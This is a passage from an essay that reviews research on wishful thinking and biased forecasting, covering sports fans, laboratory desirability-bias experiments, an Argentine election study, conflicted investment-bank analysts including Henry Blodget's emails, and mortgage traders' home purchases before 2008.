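The bias was largest in close games. When a team had an even chance, Massey and colleagues estimate that about 70% of its fans picked it. This fits Kunda's view that wishes influence beliefs most when the evidence is inconclusive. Fans aren't randomly assigned to teams, so some other difference between supporters and non-supporters could still be the cause, but it would have to explain all of these patterns.

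### Fifty dollars for the right answer

A loyal fan may pick his team without believing that it will win, especially if a wrong pick costs him less than $3.50. Simmons and Massey (2012), in *Is Optimism Real?*, tested this by offering some fans a larger reward for accuracy. Early in the 2010 season, they asked 770 fans to predict the winner of one game each. A little over half were partisans, who predicted a game involving their favourite team. The rest were neutrals, who predicted a game between two teams that were neither their favourite nor their least favourite. About half of each group could win $5 for a correct answer, and the others could win $50.

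Among the partisans, 81% picked their own team for $5 and 76% did so for $50, a difference that could be due to chance. This pick was reasonable for some of them, because 54.5% of partisans supported the team that bookmakers favoured. A fan's odds of picking the stronger team were about 4.5 times a neutral's if he supported that team, and about one-fifth of a neutral's if he supported its opponent. If 75% of neutrals picked the stronger team, for example, those ratios would mean that about 93% of its own fans and 38% of its opponent's fans picked it.

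Simmons and Massey also tried to check whether the fans believed their own predictions. They counted as "true believers" only fans who gave their predicted winner more than a 50% chance, said they would be more surprised by a loss than a win, reported the highest possible motivation to be accurate, and said they genuinely believed their prediction. The 313 who met all four conditions were still biased towards their own teams, though somewhat less than the whole sample. Simmons and Massey concluded that most of the optimism was real, and that a small share of fans had probably picked teams they didn't fully believe in.

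This check is useful but not decisive, because fans earned nothing for their follow-up answers. A fan who had picked his team out of loyalty could claim to believe in it for the same reason, or might have convinced himself after picking it.

### Creating the wish in the laboratory

In the laboratory, researchers can control which outcome people want. In a 1951 experiment by Marks, children drew from packs of cards after learning how many had pictures. When only one card in ten was a picture, almost half the children expected to draw one if it would win them a point, and none did if it would lose them a point. Adults in a similar experiment two years later were much less swayed. Across all the packs, they predicted a marked card 61% of the time when it would win them points and 48% when it would lose them points.

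Krizan and Windschitl found only 17 reports of experiments that varied how much people wanted an outcome they couldn't control. They called the evidence that wishes affect expectations "surprisingly thin". In games of chance, the odds that people would predict an outcome were about 2.3 times as high when they wanted it. But when researchers asked for a probability or a level of confidence, the average effect was almost exactly zero. A handful of experiments on more realistic events, such as dart games and trivia contests, found a small average effect on likelihood judgements, but their results conflicted. In one, students were too optimistic about a teammate's chances in easy trivia categories and too pessimistic in hard ones, which left no overall bias.

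Windschitl, Smith and colleagues (2010), in *The desirability bias in predictions*, tested both kinds of question in the same game. A computer told each student that drawing a card with a certain mark would win a dollar, lose a dollar or make no difference. The experimenter, who couldn't see these values, then announced how many of the ten cards carried the mark. Some students named the card they expected, while others rated the chances on a sliding scale.

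| If the marked card would... | Share of students' predictions naming it | Average likelihood rating |
|---|---|---|
| win a dollar | 72% | 53% |
| make no difference | 48% | 50% |
| lose a dollar | 38% | 48% |

The students' wishes had a large effect on what they predicted but little effect on how likely they thought the outcome was. The bottom row is relevant to critics because it shows that people may predict an outcome less often because they don't want it. Hope had a larger effect than dread, but the experiment involved only 46 students.

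Windschitl and colleagues suggest that people often judge the evidence fairly but guess the outcome they want when the choice feels arbitrary. They tested this by asking students trivia questions and paying them if a particular answer turned out to be true. The money had no clear effect on questions where students had at least a vague idea, such as whether a blue whale or a lion is louder. On nearly impossible questions, such as which of two unfamiliar men invented the lava lamp, students chose an answer 48% of the time when they wanted it to be true and 31% when they didn't.

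Real contests produce a similar split. In *People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments*, Park, Windschitl and colleagues assigned students to one of two basketball teams by coin toss and promised them a candy bar if their team won. The students watched a recorded game until ten seconds before the end, when one team led by a point. Of those asked which team would win, 75% named their own. Of those asked which team was more likely to win, 49% did. The two questions are logically almost the same and offered the same two answers, but the researchers argue that people feel freer to follow a hunch when asked for a prediction.

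In a second experiment, which used an obstacle race, the difference came entirely from students assigned to the runner in second place. Of these, 82% predicted that he would win, but only 44% called him the more likely winner. Their wishes may still have affected their view of the odds, since only 15% of the students assigned to the leader called the second-placed runner the more likely winner.

Outcomes in technology depend partly on luck and partly on facts that forecasters don't know. In *The Desirability Bias in Predictions under Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Windschitl, Miller and colleagues combined the two by racing toy cars down a board. Students favoured their own team's cars in their predictions, especially when the two cars looked evenly matched. Courses full of random obstacles did not reliably increase this bias across the experiments, though the researchers had expected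 them to.

These results make the football findings more believable because they confirm that a preference can change a prediction even when it is assigned at random. And since a dollar or a candy bar hardly compares with years of devotion to a team, the experiments may understate the effect of strong preferences. But the football studies relied mainly on asking who would win, the kind of question most open to bias, so they may exaggerate how far fans misjudge the odds.

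### Forecasting the other side's economy

A stake in a political cause may affect forecasts differently from a dollar bet. *Motivated Forecasts* (Marino Fages, 2024) describes a preregistered experiment with 1,162 students and former students of a large public university, conducted just before the first round of Argentina's presidential election in October 2023. The main candidates were Sergio Massa, the economy minister; Patricia Bullrich, from the main opposition; and Javier Milei, who had founded a new far-right party.

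Participants forecast inflation, unemployment, and the official and black-market prices of the dollar under each possible winner, so researchers could compare each person's forecasts across candidates. A gloomy person might predict high inflation whoever won, but the gap between her forecasts for different candidates would show how much she expected the winner to matter.

Every participant had a chance to win one of thirty $100 prizes. Half could earn extra chances by forecasting the economy accurately, and the other half by accurately forecasting unrelated things, such as football results and temperatures. Separately, half of all participants learned the current values of the economic indicators before making their forecasts.

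Without a reward for accurate economic forecasts, participants' highest and lowest forecasts for the black-market dollar were 618 pesos apart on average. The reward cut this gap by 170 pesos, or 28%. It cut the gap for the official dollar by a similar proportion, though with weaker statistical support. For inflation and unemployment, most of the changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

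The gaps seem to have narrowed mainly because people became less pessimistic about candidates they opposed, rather than less hopeful about those they supported. If the same is true of technology, we should worry about critics' hostility as much as promoters' enthusiasm.

Telling people the current figures left the gaps largely unchanged, though it made forecasts of the official exchange rate less scattered. Marino Fages points out that people in unstable economies already watch such figures closely, and Argentina's prices were rising by about 12% a month. Knowing the current exchange rate also does little to help people predict how a new president would change it.

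We can't treat the gaps between the forecasts as a measure of error, because the candidates had very different plans and even a well-informed, impartial economist would have made different forecasts for each. Two of the three presidencies never happened, and the study compared the forecasts with one another, not with actual outcomes. Paying for accuracy brought the forecasts closer together, but that doesn't prove it made them more accurate.

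### How much is belief and how much is cheering

The effect of the payments gives a rough idea of how much of people's optimism is cheering. If every partisan in the $5 and $50 experiment had picked the stronger team, about 55% would have picked their own. 81% picked their own when offered $5 and 76% when offered $50, so the larger reward removed about a fifth of the excess. In Argentina, the reward removed just over a quarter of the gap in the exchange-rate forecasts and less of the gap in those for the other indicators.

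Payment may not have cleanly separated cheering from belief. A bigger reward might have removed more of what remained, and Marino Fages notes that some of it may reflect real disagreement about how the economy works. Payment can also change what people believe by making them think harder. Participants who could earn extra chances for accurate economic forecasts spent about 31 seconds longer on the questions, and some may have dropped a belief that they had held sincerely but never examined.

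Nor do payments always help. In the card experiments that Krizan and Windschitl reviewed, people showed about as much bias when researchers rewarded or stressed accuracy as when they didn't. Bets are hard to interpret too, because someone may avoid betting against the outcome she wants out of superstition, even if she judges its chances correctly. (Large private purchases, such as the houses that mortgage traders bought during the boom, put much more at risk.)

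Cheering probably accounts for some of the optimism in these studies, but given the $50 experiment, it is unlikely to account for most of it. The laboratory results also suggest a third possibility besides belief and cheering. A fan may know that his team is the underdog and still sincerely predict that it will win, because he treats the prediction as a hunch.

### From football to technology

Experts can also predict an outcome that they consider unlikely. Park and colleagues mention a 2020 study of petroleum exploration specialists, many of whom predicted that a well would succeed even though they had put its chances below 30%. A robotics founder who says "we will launch in 2028" might likewise give a much more cautious answer if someone asked her for the probability. Asking for it takes little effort and may remove some of the bias, leaving the listener less to correct for.

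Other features of technology forecasting could make wishful thinking worse than it is in football. Evidence about an unfinished product is often ambiguous, and the football fans and toy-car forecasters were most biased when the evidence was evenly balanced. Feedback is also slower. The fans remained too optimistic even though they saw a result nearly every week, and someone forecasting a product launch may wait five years for one result. Krizan and Windschitl suggest that people restrain their wishful thinking when they expect someone to check their predictions. A distant deadline may weaken that restraint, particularly if the forecaster expects to have changed jobs by then.

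Expertise might work in the other direction. Students were harder to influence on trivia questions when they knew something relevant, and an engineer with years of test results has less need to guess. But knowledge didn't protect the football fans, who knew their own teams well. Krizan and Windschitl cite a study that found a link between preferences and expectations even among professional investment managers, but like the polls of voters, it can't show which caused which.

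A founder, unlike a fan, can also influence the result. If wanting the robot to launch early leads her to hire more engineers, an early launch becomes more likely, and some of her optimism is justified. Krizan and Windschitl left such cases out of their review for this reason. Subtracting the football study's 16 to 19 points of bias from a founder's confidence would therefore be a mistake.

Unlike the fans, who earned money only if their forecasts were right, the founder can profit as soon as investors believe her.

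## Investment-bank analysts and newly listed companies

Stock analysts at investment banks can also profit when investors believe them, and their claims are much better documented than those of technology founders. They rate thousands of companies on standard scales, and anyone can look up how the shares performed afterward. Many of these companies pay the analyst's employer. Analysts at other banks often rate the same companies at the same time, so their ratings can be used for comparison.

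### Who pays the analyst

When a company first sells shares to the public, in an initial public offering (IPO), it hires a bank to manage the sale. This bank, the lead underwriter, investigates the company, sets the price, finds buyers and earns a fee. Analysts elsewhere in the bank advise investors on which shares to buy. Investors want to know whether the new shares are overpriced, but the company wants the analysts to recommend them, and the bank hopes the company will hire it again for its next share sale or merger.

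*Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Michaely and Womack, 1999) describes how US banks paid their analysts. Part of the pay depended on reputation, which banks judged largely by a magazine's yearly poll of more than 750 money managers and institutions. The poll ranked analysts on stock picking, earnings estimates, written reports and overall service, and only the first two have much to do with accuracy. The rest of an analyst's pay depended on how much money the analyst brought in. Analysts who helped win underwriting business could earn bonuses two to four times those of analysts who didn't. In 1992 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on a Morgan Stanley memo that set out the policy that "we do not make negative or controversial comments about our clients".

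Analysts gained both from being right and from pleasing clients. They might also have known more about a client than other outsiders did, because they had often helped to investigate it before the share sale.

### The 391 listings of 1990 and 1991

Michaely and Womack tested whether underwriters' analysts have superior information or are biased by a conflict of interest. If they have superior information, their recommendations should move share prices more than other analysts' recommendations, and the shares they pick should do better afterwards. If they are biased, the shares they pick should do worse, and investors who suspect the bias should react less to the advice. Biased analysts might also be especially likely to recommend a client whose share price has been falling, since that is when the client most needs help.

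The study covers 391 companies that listed in 1990 and 1991. Underwriters could not publish opinions on a new company's value until 25 days after the sale, when its "quiet period" ended. In the following month, lead underwriters' analysts issued 50% more "buy" recommendations than analysts at all the other firms combined. Over the first year the totals were nearly equal, at 112 and 102, so the underwriters' analysts were mainly quicker. Of 360 recommendations of all kinds, only three were "sell", and none of those came from a lead underwriter.

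The table shows how the shares performed around each "buy" recommendation. An excess return is a share's return minus the return on shares of similarly sized companies.

| | "Buy" from the lead underwriter | "Buy" from another firm |
|---|---|---|
| Average excess return, 30 trading days before | −1.6% | +4.1% |
| Average excess return, three days around the advice | +2.7% | +4.4% |
| Average excess return, one year from the advice | −5.3% | +13.1% |
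| Share of stocks with a positive excess return after a year | 41% | 51% |

Every row supports the bias hypothesis, but some do so more strongly than others. The gap between 2.7% and 4.4% suggests that investors trusted the underwriters' analysts less, but it could easily be due to chance. The gap of 18 percentage points after a year is much harder to attribute to chance.

Michaely and Womack also report a larger gap over the two years after listing. The 63 companies that only their own underwriter recommended trailed similar companies by 18% on average, while the 44 that only other firms recommended beat similar companies by 45%. This difference of 63 percentage points overstates the value of the independent advice, because returns are measured from the IPO and not from the recommendation. Other firms' analysts could wait to see which new companies did well before recommending them, so the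 comparison includes gains that came before their recommendations.

A further test compared each bank with itself. For 12 of the 14 major banks, the newly listed companies that the bank recommended but had not underwritten did better than the clients it recommended. If there were really no difference, a result at least that lopsided would come up about once in 155 tries. Lack of skill can't explain it, since the same banks picked well when they had no client to please. (They also had more companies to choose from outside their own client list, which may have helped.)

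Once Michaely and Womack accounted for recommendations from other firms, an underwriter's "buy" recommendation had no statistically clear relationship with two-year returns. Its likelihood ratio was about 1, the same as for praise from a promoter who praises everything, so it was evidence neither for nor against the stock.

### Companies may choose banks that already like them

These results don't establish that analysts slanted their advice to please clients. A company choosing among several banks may well choose the one that values it most highly, and that bank's analyst could then be too optimistic without any pressure from her employer.

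Michaely and Womack could not rule out honest optimism using share prices, so they described their findings to 26 finance professionals and asked whether honest optimism or strategic bias was the more convincing explanation. Twenty-three chose strategic bias, including 10 of the 13 who worked in investment banking. The bankers' answers carry some weight because they reflected badly on their own industry. But the bankers were giving an opinion about that industry, not admitting to bias of their own, and newspapers had been offering the same explanation for years.

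Other studies measure how quickly analysts change their recommendations. Carapeto and Gietzmann (2006), in *Bias in Affiliated Sell Side Analyst Recommendations*, describe a 2005 study by O'Brien and colleagues, which found that analysts were slower to downgrade a company if their bank had underwritten its shares. A company might sensibly choose a bank whose analyst likes it, but O'Brien and colleagues saw no reason for it to prefer an analyst who is slow to downgrade, except to keep bad news from investors. Carapeto and Gietzmann found the same in the UK, where every listed company must keep a standing adviser on its dealings with the stock market, usually from an investment bank. Analysts at the adviser's bank were slower than others to downgrade the company and faster to upgrade it.

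This is suggestive, but a sincere enthusiast is also slow to give up on a company. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2009), in *Do Security Analysts Speak In Two Tongues?*, better separated sincerity from strategy by comparing analysts' recommendations with their earnings forecasts. An analyst who is sincerely too optimistic about a company should be too optimistic in both, but one who wants to please its managers has a reason to combine a "buy" recommendation with an earnings forecast low enough for the company to beat. They found that among analysts whose banks had ties to the company, those with the most positive recommendations made the most negative forecasts. Other analysts did not show this pattern. The analysts with ties were also more likely to lower their forecasts just before an earnings announcement.

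Simple optimism can't produce that combination, so at least some of these analysts were acting strategically. But analysts varied a great deal, and those who acted strategically tended to keep doing so. An analyst's past behavior is therefore more useful to know than whether their bank works for the company. Guerrero makes a similar argument about experts in general.

### The internet boom

More money was at stake at the end of the decade. The Nasdaq index, which contains many technology companies, rose from about 2,000 at the start of 1999 to 5,048 in March 2000 and then fell back to near its starting level. *Dotcom Bubble and Underpricing* also reports that new shares rose above their offer price by an average of about 14% from 1991 to 1998 and 65% in 1999 and 2000.

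Bradley, Jordan and Ritter (2008), in *Analyst Behavior Following IPOs*, examined more than 7,400 recommendations on companies that listed in those two years. Almost all the analysts who began covering a company at the end of its quiet period worked for banks that had helped sell its shares, while most of those who started later did not. This difference in timing may help explain the earlier finding about how investors reacted. Investors know when a quiet period will end and may expect a "buy" that day, so the recommendation may move the share price less. After adjusting for timing and for features of the recommendations, Bradley and colleagues found no sign that investors discounted the conflicted analysts' advice.

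*Comparing the stock recommendation performance of investment banks and independent research firms* (Barber, Lehavy and Trueman, 2007) found that from January 1996 to June 2003, "buy" recommendations from research firms that did no banking beat those from investment banks by 3.1 hundredths of a percentage point per day, or almost 8 percentage points a year. Most of the banks' underperformance came after the Nasdaq peaked, according to *Buying stocks?*, a University of Michigan press release about the study. This timing fits the evidence that conflicted analysts are slow to downgrade. Their reluctance to withdraw a "buy" cost investors little while prices were rising, but a lot when prices collapsed.

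The banks did better on negative advice, with their "hold" and "sell" recommendations beating the independent firms' by about 4 points a year, according to UC Davis' *Independents Outperformed Banks on Stock Advice, Study Says*. Refusing to recommend a company goes against a bank analyst's interest because it risks her employer's business. An investor who ignored the banks because of their conflicts of interest would have avoided some bad purchases but missed the banks' most useful warnings.

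### What Henry Blodget wrote in private

Researchers rarely see what a promoter privately believed. An investigation by Eliot Spitzer, New York's attorney general, revealed some of the private views of Merrill Lynch's internet analysts, whose team Henry Blodget led. The SEC, the US stock market regulator, later included many of the team's emails in a complaint against Blodget.

Merrill rated shares from 1 ("buy") to 5 ("sell"), with one rating for the next year and another for the longer term. Blodget never gave an internet company a 4 or a 5 from 1999 to 2001. In October 2000, while InfoSpace had the top rating on both measures, he asked a colleague to take "this piece of junk" off whatever list it was on. The same month, when shares in Internet Capital Group were trading at $12 to $15, he wrote that they were "Going to 5", meaning $5 a share, a fall of roughly 60%. Merrill's rating for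 the coming year was "accumulate", which was supposed to mean a rise of 10% to 20%.

In January 2001, Merrill began covering GoTo.com, an advertising company whose European branch had hired Merrill to raise money. Merrill rated the stock neutral for the first year and "buy" after that. The day coverage began, a client asked what was interesting about GoTo except banking fees, and Blodget replied, "nothin". GoTo's managers had also pushed Merrill for more optimistic numbers. According to the attorney general's account, described in the Los Angeles Business Journal's *Overture's 'Victim' Role in Merrill Controversy Open to Interpretation*, the analysts' draft predicted that GoTo would become profitable in early 2003, but the published report changed this to some time in 2002.

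The gap between the emails and the published ratings is good evidence of deception. The emails also show that money mattered. Blodget reported that his group had worked on more than 52 completed or potential banking deals in a year, and estimated that its deals had brought in about $115 million. One day in May 2001, GoTo seemed likely to choose another bank for its next share sale. A colleague sent Blodget a draft downgrade that same day, and he replied approvingly, with an obscenity. He published the downgrade on the morning GoTo announced its underwriters, which did not include Merrill.

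But other emails suggest that some of the optimism began as sincere belief. In a July 2000 email to Blodget, an analyst who covered InfoSpace with him said he still believed in the company's long-term prospects. When shares in LifeMinders fell to $4, about ten weeks after Blodget first recommended them at almost $23, he cursed the company and blamed himself for giving it the benefit of the doubt. He kept the rating anyway, so he seems to have been honestly mistaken at first and deceptive later. The complaint also says that the internet team vetoed banking deals when it couldn't support a favourable rating, so the analysts' honest opinions had some influence on which clients Merrill took on.

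Regulators chose these emails to win a case. We don't know how many others matched the published ratings, so we can't infer from these how common deception was at Merrill, let alone at other banks. In a message that CNN/Money (2002) quotes, Blodget wrote that he was becoming less willing to go easy on companies, whatever "temper-tantrums" and threats might follow.

An insincere recommendation can also turn out well, as it did with GoTo. The shares traded a little above $10 when Merrill began covering the company and closed at $23.78 on the day of the downgrade in June. An investor who bought when coverage began, contrary to Blodget's private view, would have more than doubled her money in five months.

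### The Global Settlement

In 2003, ten large banks agreed to pay $1.4 billion under the Global Settlement, which also required them to separate analysts physically from investment bankers and to disclose conflicts of interest in their research reports. Two more banks joined in 2004. Rules that applied to nearly all US securities firms from July 2002 had already banned paying analysts for specific banking deals.

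These reforms were close to an experiment, because the rules changed for everyone but only some banks faced large fines, bad publicity and the threat of harsher treatment next time. Larocque (2017), in *Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias*, describes a study with Shane Corwin and Michael Stegemoller of recommendations from 1998 to 2009. They measured whether analysts rated their own bank's clients more generously, relative to the median rating for each company. This bias fell by as much as 81% at the 12 banks in the settlement and had disappeared there by the end of the period, but it remained strong at other banks.

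This result is hard to explain if the bias came entirely from companies choosing banks that already liked them, because companies could still do that after 2003, at the 12 banks as well as at the others. However, the reforms also barred analysts from the meetings where banks competed for clients, which may have made it harder for companies to choose a bank for its analyst's enthusiasm. The settlement is strong evidence that the banks' incentives created much of the bias, but it doesn't completely separate the effect of those incentives from the effect of companies' choice of banks.

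The remaining bias at the 12 banks came from analysts who had worked there before the settlement, while analysts who joined later showed none. Both groups worked under the same rules, so the earlier analysts may have kept their habits, their friendships with clients or a real belief in the companies. Larocque suggests that the banks changed their culture, training or hiring.

Other studies broadly agree that the reforms worked, but disagree on how widely. Madureira (2004), in *Conflicts of Interest, Regulations, and Stock Recommendations*, found that before the rules changed, having underwritten a company's shares raised the odds of an optimistic rating by 50%. (If 60% of other analysts' ratings were optimistic, for example, about 69% of the underwriter's would be.) The effect had largely gone by the end of 2003. Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock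 Recommendations*, found that optimistic ratings became rarer and more informative. But *The IPO Quiet Period Revisited* (2004), which looked at newly listed companies after the July 2002 rules, found that their underwriters' analysts still gave mostly favourable ratings as soon as they could. The main practical change was that they had to wait 15 days longer.

The SEC announced in December 2025 that it had consented to lifting the settlement's remaining restrictions, partly because an industry rule from 2015 covers the same conflicts (*Global Research Analyst Settlement*, 2025). A judge granted the request to lift them in Morgan Stanley's case 11 days later (NYU, 2025).

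### Where the conflict did not hurt accuracy

A recommendation is vaguer than an earnings forecast and harder to check. An analyst who says "buy" can always argue that the shares will recover, but a forecast of next quarter's earnings can be compared with the actual figure within months. Analysts with conflicts of interest have done much better on earnings forecasts than on recommendations. Michaely and Womack cite a 1995 study by Dugar and Nathan, which found that analysts whose banks did business with a company were more optimistic about it than other analysts, but their earnings forecasts were just as accurate on average. In *Underwriting relationships, analysts' earnings forecasts and investment recommendations*, Lin and McNichols (1998) found that underwriters' analysts gave more favourable recommendations and forecasts of long-term growth, but generally not higher earnings forecasts.

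*Analyst Conflicts and Research Quality* (Agrawal and Chen, 2012) looked for the same pattern across many firms. According to CXO Advisory's summary, the study covered 3,000 analysts and measured their conflicts by how much their employers relied on income from banking and from trading commissions. Neither the bias nor the accuracy of their quarterly forecasts varied systematically with these conflicts. Forecasts of long-term earnings were higher at firms that relied more on commissions, perhaps because analysts risk less of their reputation on claims that nobody can check for years.

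*Do Analyst Conflicts Matter?* (Agrawal and Chen, 2008) cites a study by Jacob, Rock and Weber in which investment banks' analysts, despite their conflicts of interest, made more accurate and less optimistic short-term earnings forecasts than independent research firms did. Banks may hire better analysts or give them more resources, so this doesn't show that the conflicts helped. Still, someone who wanted to know next quarter's earnings would have been wrong to prefer the independent firms just because they were independent.

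A stake may still have influenced these forecasts, despite their equal accuracy. Some conflicted analysts seem to have lowered their forecasts on purpose, so errors in opposite directions may cancel out in the averages. Li and Xing (2019), in *The cost of speaking in two tongues*, found that analysts who paired a high recommendation with a low forecast were less accurate about those companies but in return were more likely to keep their jobs or avoid demotion.

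Puckett (2004) examined ratings issued soon after IPOs and found that lead underwriters' analysts were too optimistic about long-term growth, but their recommendations were no more optimistic than those of other analysts. The second finding conflicts with most other studies and suggests that the size of the bias depends on the period and on how researchers measure it.

Analysts at investment funds advise their own fund managers in private and have no underwriting clients to please. Groysberg, Healy and colleagues point out in *The Stock Selection and Performance of Buy-Side Analysts* (2012) that researchers have concentrated almost entirely on analysts at banks and brokerages. If conflicts of interest were the main source of error, fund analysts should forecast better. Boris Groysberg, Paul Healy and Craig Chapman tested this in 2008 with earnings forecasts from one large fund company. The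 fund's analysts were more optimistic and less accurate than those at banks and brokerages, seemingly in part because the company was more willing to keep analysts who forecast badly. Bank analysts also work in public, where clients and rivals can see their mistakes. The study covers only one company, but it is a reason not to assume that people without an obvious stake will be more accurate.

### Could a biased report carry inside information?

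In *Conflict or Credibility*, Spindler (2004) goes further and argues that the conflicts benefited investors. A company about to list may have good news about its future but be afraid to share it, because US law makes it liable if statements in its sales document turn out to be wrong. Investors then can't tell good companies from bad ones, and they won't pay full price for either. The underwriter has studied the company and knows more than investors do. If the underwriter promises favourable research and the company then fails, it risks lawsuits and damage to its reputation, so it should make such promises mainly to companies it thinks are good. Investors who understand this can treat the promise as a sign of good news that the company can't announce itself.

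Spindler's theory would explain why companies cared so much about their own underwriter's analyst when everyone knew about the conflict. Merrill's vetoes also give it some support. Shares performed poorly after underwriters recommended them, which looks like evidence against the theory, but Spindler replies that investors would have learned the good news at the time of the IPO, so the later recommendation should have had no further effect. He points out that Michaely and Womack's own analysis found no significant effect on long-term returns.

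The theory only works, though, if banks lose by making false promises, and before 2002 they seldom did. Analysts who recommended bad companies often received bonuses for it. If a bank would promise favourable research to almost any company that paid, investors could learn very little from the promise. The GoTo emails seem closer to this case, since Merrill's team saw little reason to own the shares but still recommended them for the long term. Spindler may be right about some banks and companies, but he offers a model and does not measure how often the signal was true.

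### How investors responded

Biased advice does less damage if listeners correct for it. In a 2008 study, Agrawal and Chen tested whether investors do, using more than 110,000 recommendations by over 4,000 analysts between 1994 and 2003. They again measured conflict by the shares of revenue that the analyst's employer earned from banking and from commissions, so a company's choice of a friendly underwriter could not easily distort the results.

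If investors sensibly discount conflicted analysts' advice, prices should rise less after those analysts' upgrades than after unconflicted analysts' upgrades, and fall more after their downgrades. Trading volume should also be lower after their upgrades, which are predictable, and higher after their downgrades, which are surprising. After a year, shares should have done equally well whoever recommended them, because investors had already allowed for the bias. If investors are naive, they should react equally to all analysts at first and then lose more money on the conflicted analysts' advice.

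Agrawal and Chen found that conflicted analysts gave higher ratings, but their upgrades moved prices less and their downgrades moved prices more. Returns over the following year had no systematic relationship with the size of the conflict. This pattern, which held even at the height of the internet boom, would be expected if investors sensibly discounted the analysts' optimism.

However, Michaely and Womack, and later Madureira, found that investors only partly discounted underwriters' recommendations, and Bradley and colleagues found no discount at all after accounting for timing. The studies measured different things. A bank's overall reliance on banking fees is public and fairly stable, so investors can learn to allow for it, but it is only a rough guide to how biased an analyst is about a particular client. On balance, investors seem to have corrected in the right direction, but probably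 not enough where the conflict of interest was strongest.

Market prices also hide differences between investors. Professionals with a lot of money can keep prices sensible while amateurs buy at the wrong moment. Institutional Investor's *After Regulators Cracked Down, Wall Street Banks Cleaned Up Their Research* describes a study of 3,563 "top picks", the shares that analysts single out from their other recommendations, between 1999 and 2016. Top picks were more likely than ordinary "buys" to be shares in the bank's own clients, yet they were better investments. Large institutions were less likely to buy the bad ones, while small investors couldn't tell the good ones from the bad. Sinan Gokkaya, who co-wrote the study, points out that institutions can talk to analysts directly and learn things that aren't in the published report. Blodget sent his "nothin" to an institutional client.

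An obvious remedy is to make advisers disclose their conflicts of interest. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in an experiment published in 2005. Some participants estimated the value of coins in a jar that they could see only briefly and from a distance. Others, who could examine the jar closely, sent them advice. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others earned more when it was high. The researchers told only some of the estimators about the advisers' incentive to encourage high estimates.

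Advisers with this incentive gave inflated advice, and inflated it further when they knew the estimators had been warned. The warned estimators discounted the advice, but too little to offset the extra exaggeration, so they ended up worse off than those who received no warning. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers exaggerated to counteract the discount they expected, and that disclosure may have made them feel less guilty about misleading someone. The same could happen with launch dates. A listener who has learned to add two years to a founder's forecasts will add too little if the founder responds by naming a date three years too early.

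Disclosure may work better in finance than it did in the experiment, because stock analysts have reputations to protect and the experiment's advisers had none. But Spindler notes that even before the reforms, banks had to disclose in their research reports if they had managed a company's public share sale in the previous three years. Investors who bought shares on an underwriter's advice during the boom could often have read about the conflict in the same report.

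## Mortgage traders who bought houses in the boom

The people who packaged American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis also bought and sold homes of their own. Mortgage securitization is a financial innovation rather than a machine, but records of those transactions offer a rare test of whether people with a stake believed what their business required them to believe. Few promoters leave behind private emails as revealing as Blodget's.

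In securitization, a lender makes home loans and sells them to a bank. The bank pools thousands of loans and sells investors the right to the borrowers' monthly payments. It usually divides these rights into slices, and the slices that get paid first carry less risk. The lender gets its money back and can lend again, but it has less reason to check whether borrowers can repay, because somebody else will bear the loss. The business depended on house prices not falling across most of the country at once. Prices in 20 large metropolitan areas doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30%.

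After the crash, many people concluded that Wall Street had seen it coming and sold mortgage securities anyway. An official US inquiry reported that "alarm bells were clanging inside financial institutions". If the people who worked most closely with mortgages saw the crash coming, we would expect them to have protected their own money.

### Four hundred traders and their homes

*Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) examines the home purchases and sales of 400 people who worked with securitized mortgages. This section calls them traders, though some had other jobs. The researchers started with a list of 1,760 people registered for an industry conference in Las Vegas in early 2006, and searched public records until they had data on 400. Most were vice presidents or managing directors. They worked at 176 firms, and the researchers deliberately included many from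 firms at the centre of the crisis, such as Lehman Brothers and Countrywide. Their work involved pricing the securities, so they were well placed to notice trouble.

The study has two comparison groups of 400 people each. One is stock analysts who covered large companies other than homebuilders. They worked for similar firms and also earned more during the boom, but had no special knowledge of housing. The other is lawyers outside real estate, matched to the traders by age and location.

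A home is a large part of most people's wealth, so buyers have good reason to think honestly about where prices are heading, whatever their employers want them to say. The shares employees hold in their own company are a poorer guide to their beliefs than their home purchases, because some people hold shares out of loyalty.

Someone who was sure that a crash was close might have sold a home or moved to a cheaper one between 2004 and 2006, which Cheng and colleagues call "market timing". But moving is expensive, and people can recognize a bubble without knowing when it will burst. The researchers therefore also tested for caution by checking whether traders avoided buying a second home or moving to a more expensive home. They left out first homes because people often buy these because of their stage of life.

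| | Traders | Stock analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes sold without a replacement, per 100 homeowners a year, 2004–2006 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Second homes and moves to costlier homes, per 100 homeowners a year, 2004–2006 | 9.7 | 7.2 | 6.6 |
| Share of homes bought in 2004–2006 that the owner sold in 2007 or 2008 | 16% | 7% | 5% |
| Effect of buying and selling on returns, 2000–2010 (percentage points) | −3.8 | −2.0 | −2.0 |

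Traders did not time the market or hold back from buying. The gap in purchases was widest in 2005, when traders bought 12 second or costlier homes per 100 homeowners, compared with 7 for the analysts and 8 for the lawyers. Traders also bought clearly more than either group in 2004 and 2005 combined, after adjusting for age and existing second homes. However, among the 78 traders and 136 analysts who worked at the same 19 firms, the gap in those two years could have been due to chance, though it was clear in the two years before and the two years after. The study is therefore stronger evidence that traders failed to foresee the crash than that they were more optimistic than everyone else.

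Traders also didn't become more careful where the bubble was larger. In 2004 and 2005, they outbought analysts by about 22 homes per 100 homeowners a year in Southern California, where prices rose and fell most sharply, and by about 5 in the New York area. (The California figure comes from only 52 people.)

The last row of the table compares what people earned with what they would have earned by keeping the homes they owned at the start of 2000. Buying and selling left all three groups worse off, especially traders. After adjusting for age, traders did 2.7 percentage points worse than analysts, which is unlikely to be due to chance, and 1.8 points worse than lawyers, which could be due to chance. These numbers are small partly because the calculation assumes that everyone paid cash and kept plenty in reserve. The gaps double if it assumes people had half as much cash.

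The traders most open to suspicion are the 161 who worked for firms selling the securities, since they might have known that the securities were bad. If they had known, they should have done better with their own homes than the 239 who worked for firms buying the securities, but they did 6 points worse. When Cheng and colleagues gave every home the same starting value, so that expensive homes didn't dominate, the gap shrank to about 2 points and could have been chance. Neither result suggests that the sellers knew more than the buyers.

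### Could they have known and bought anyway?

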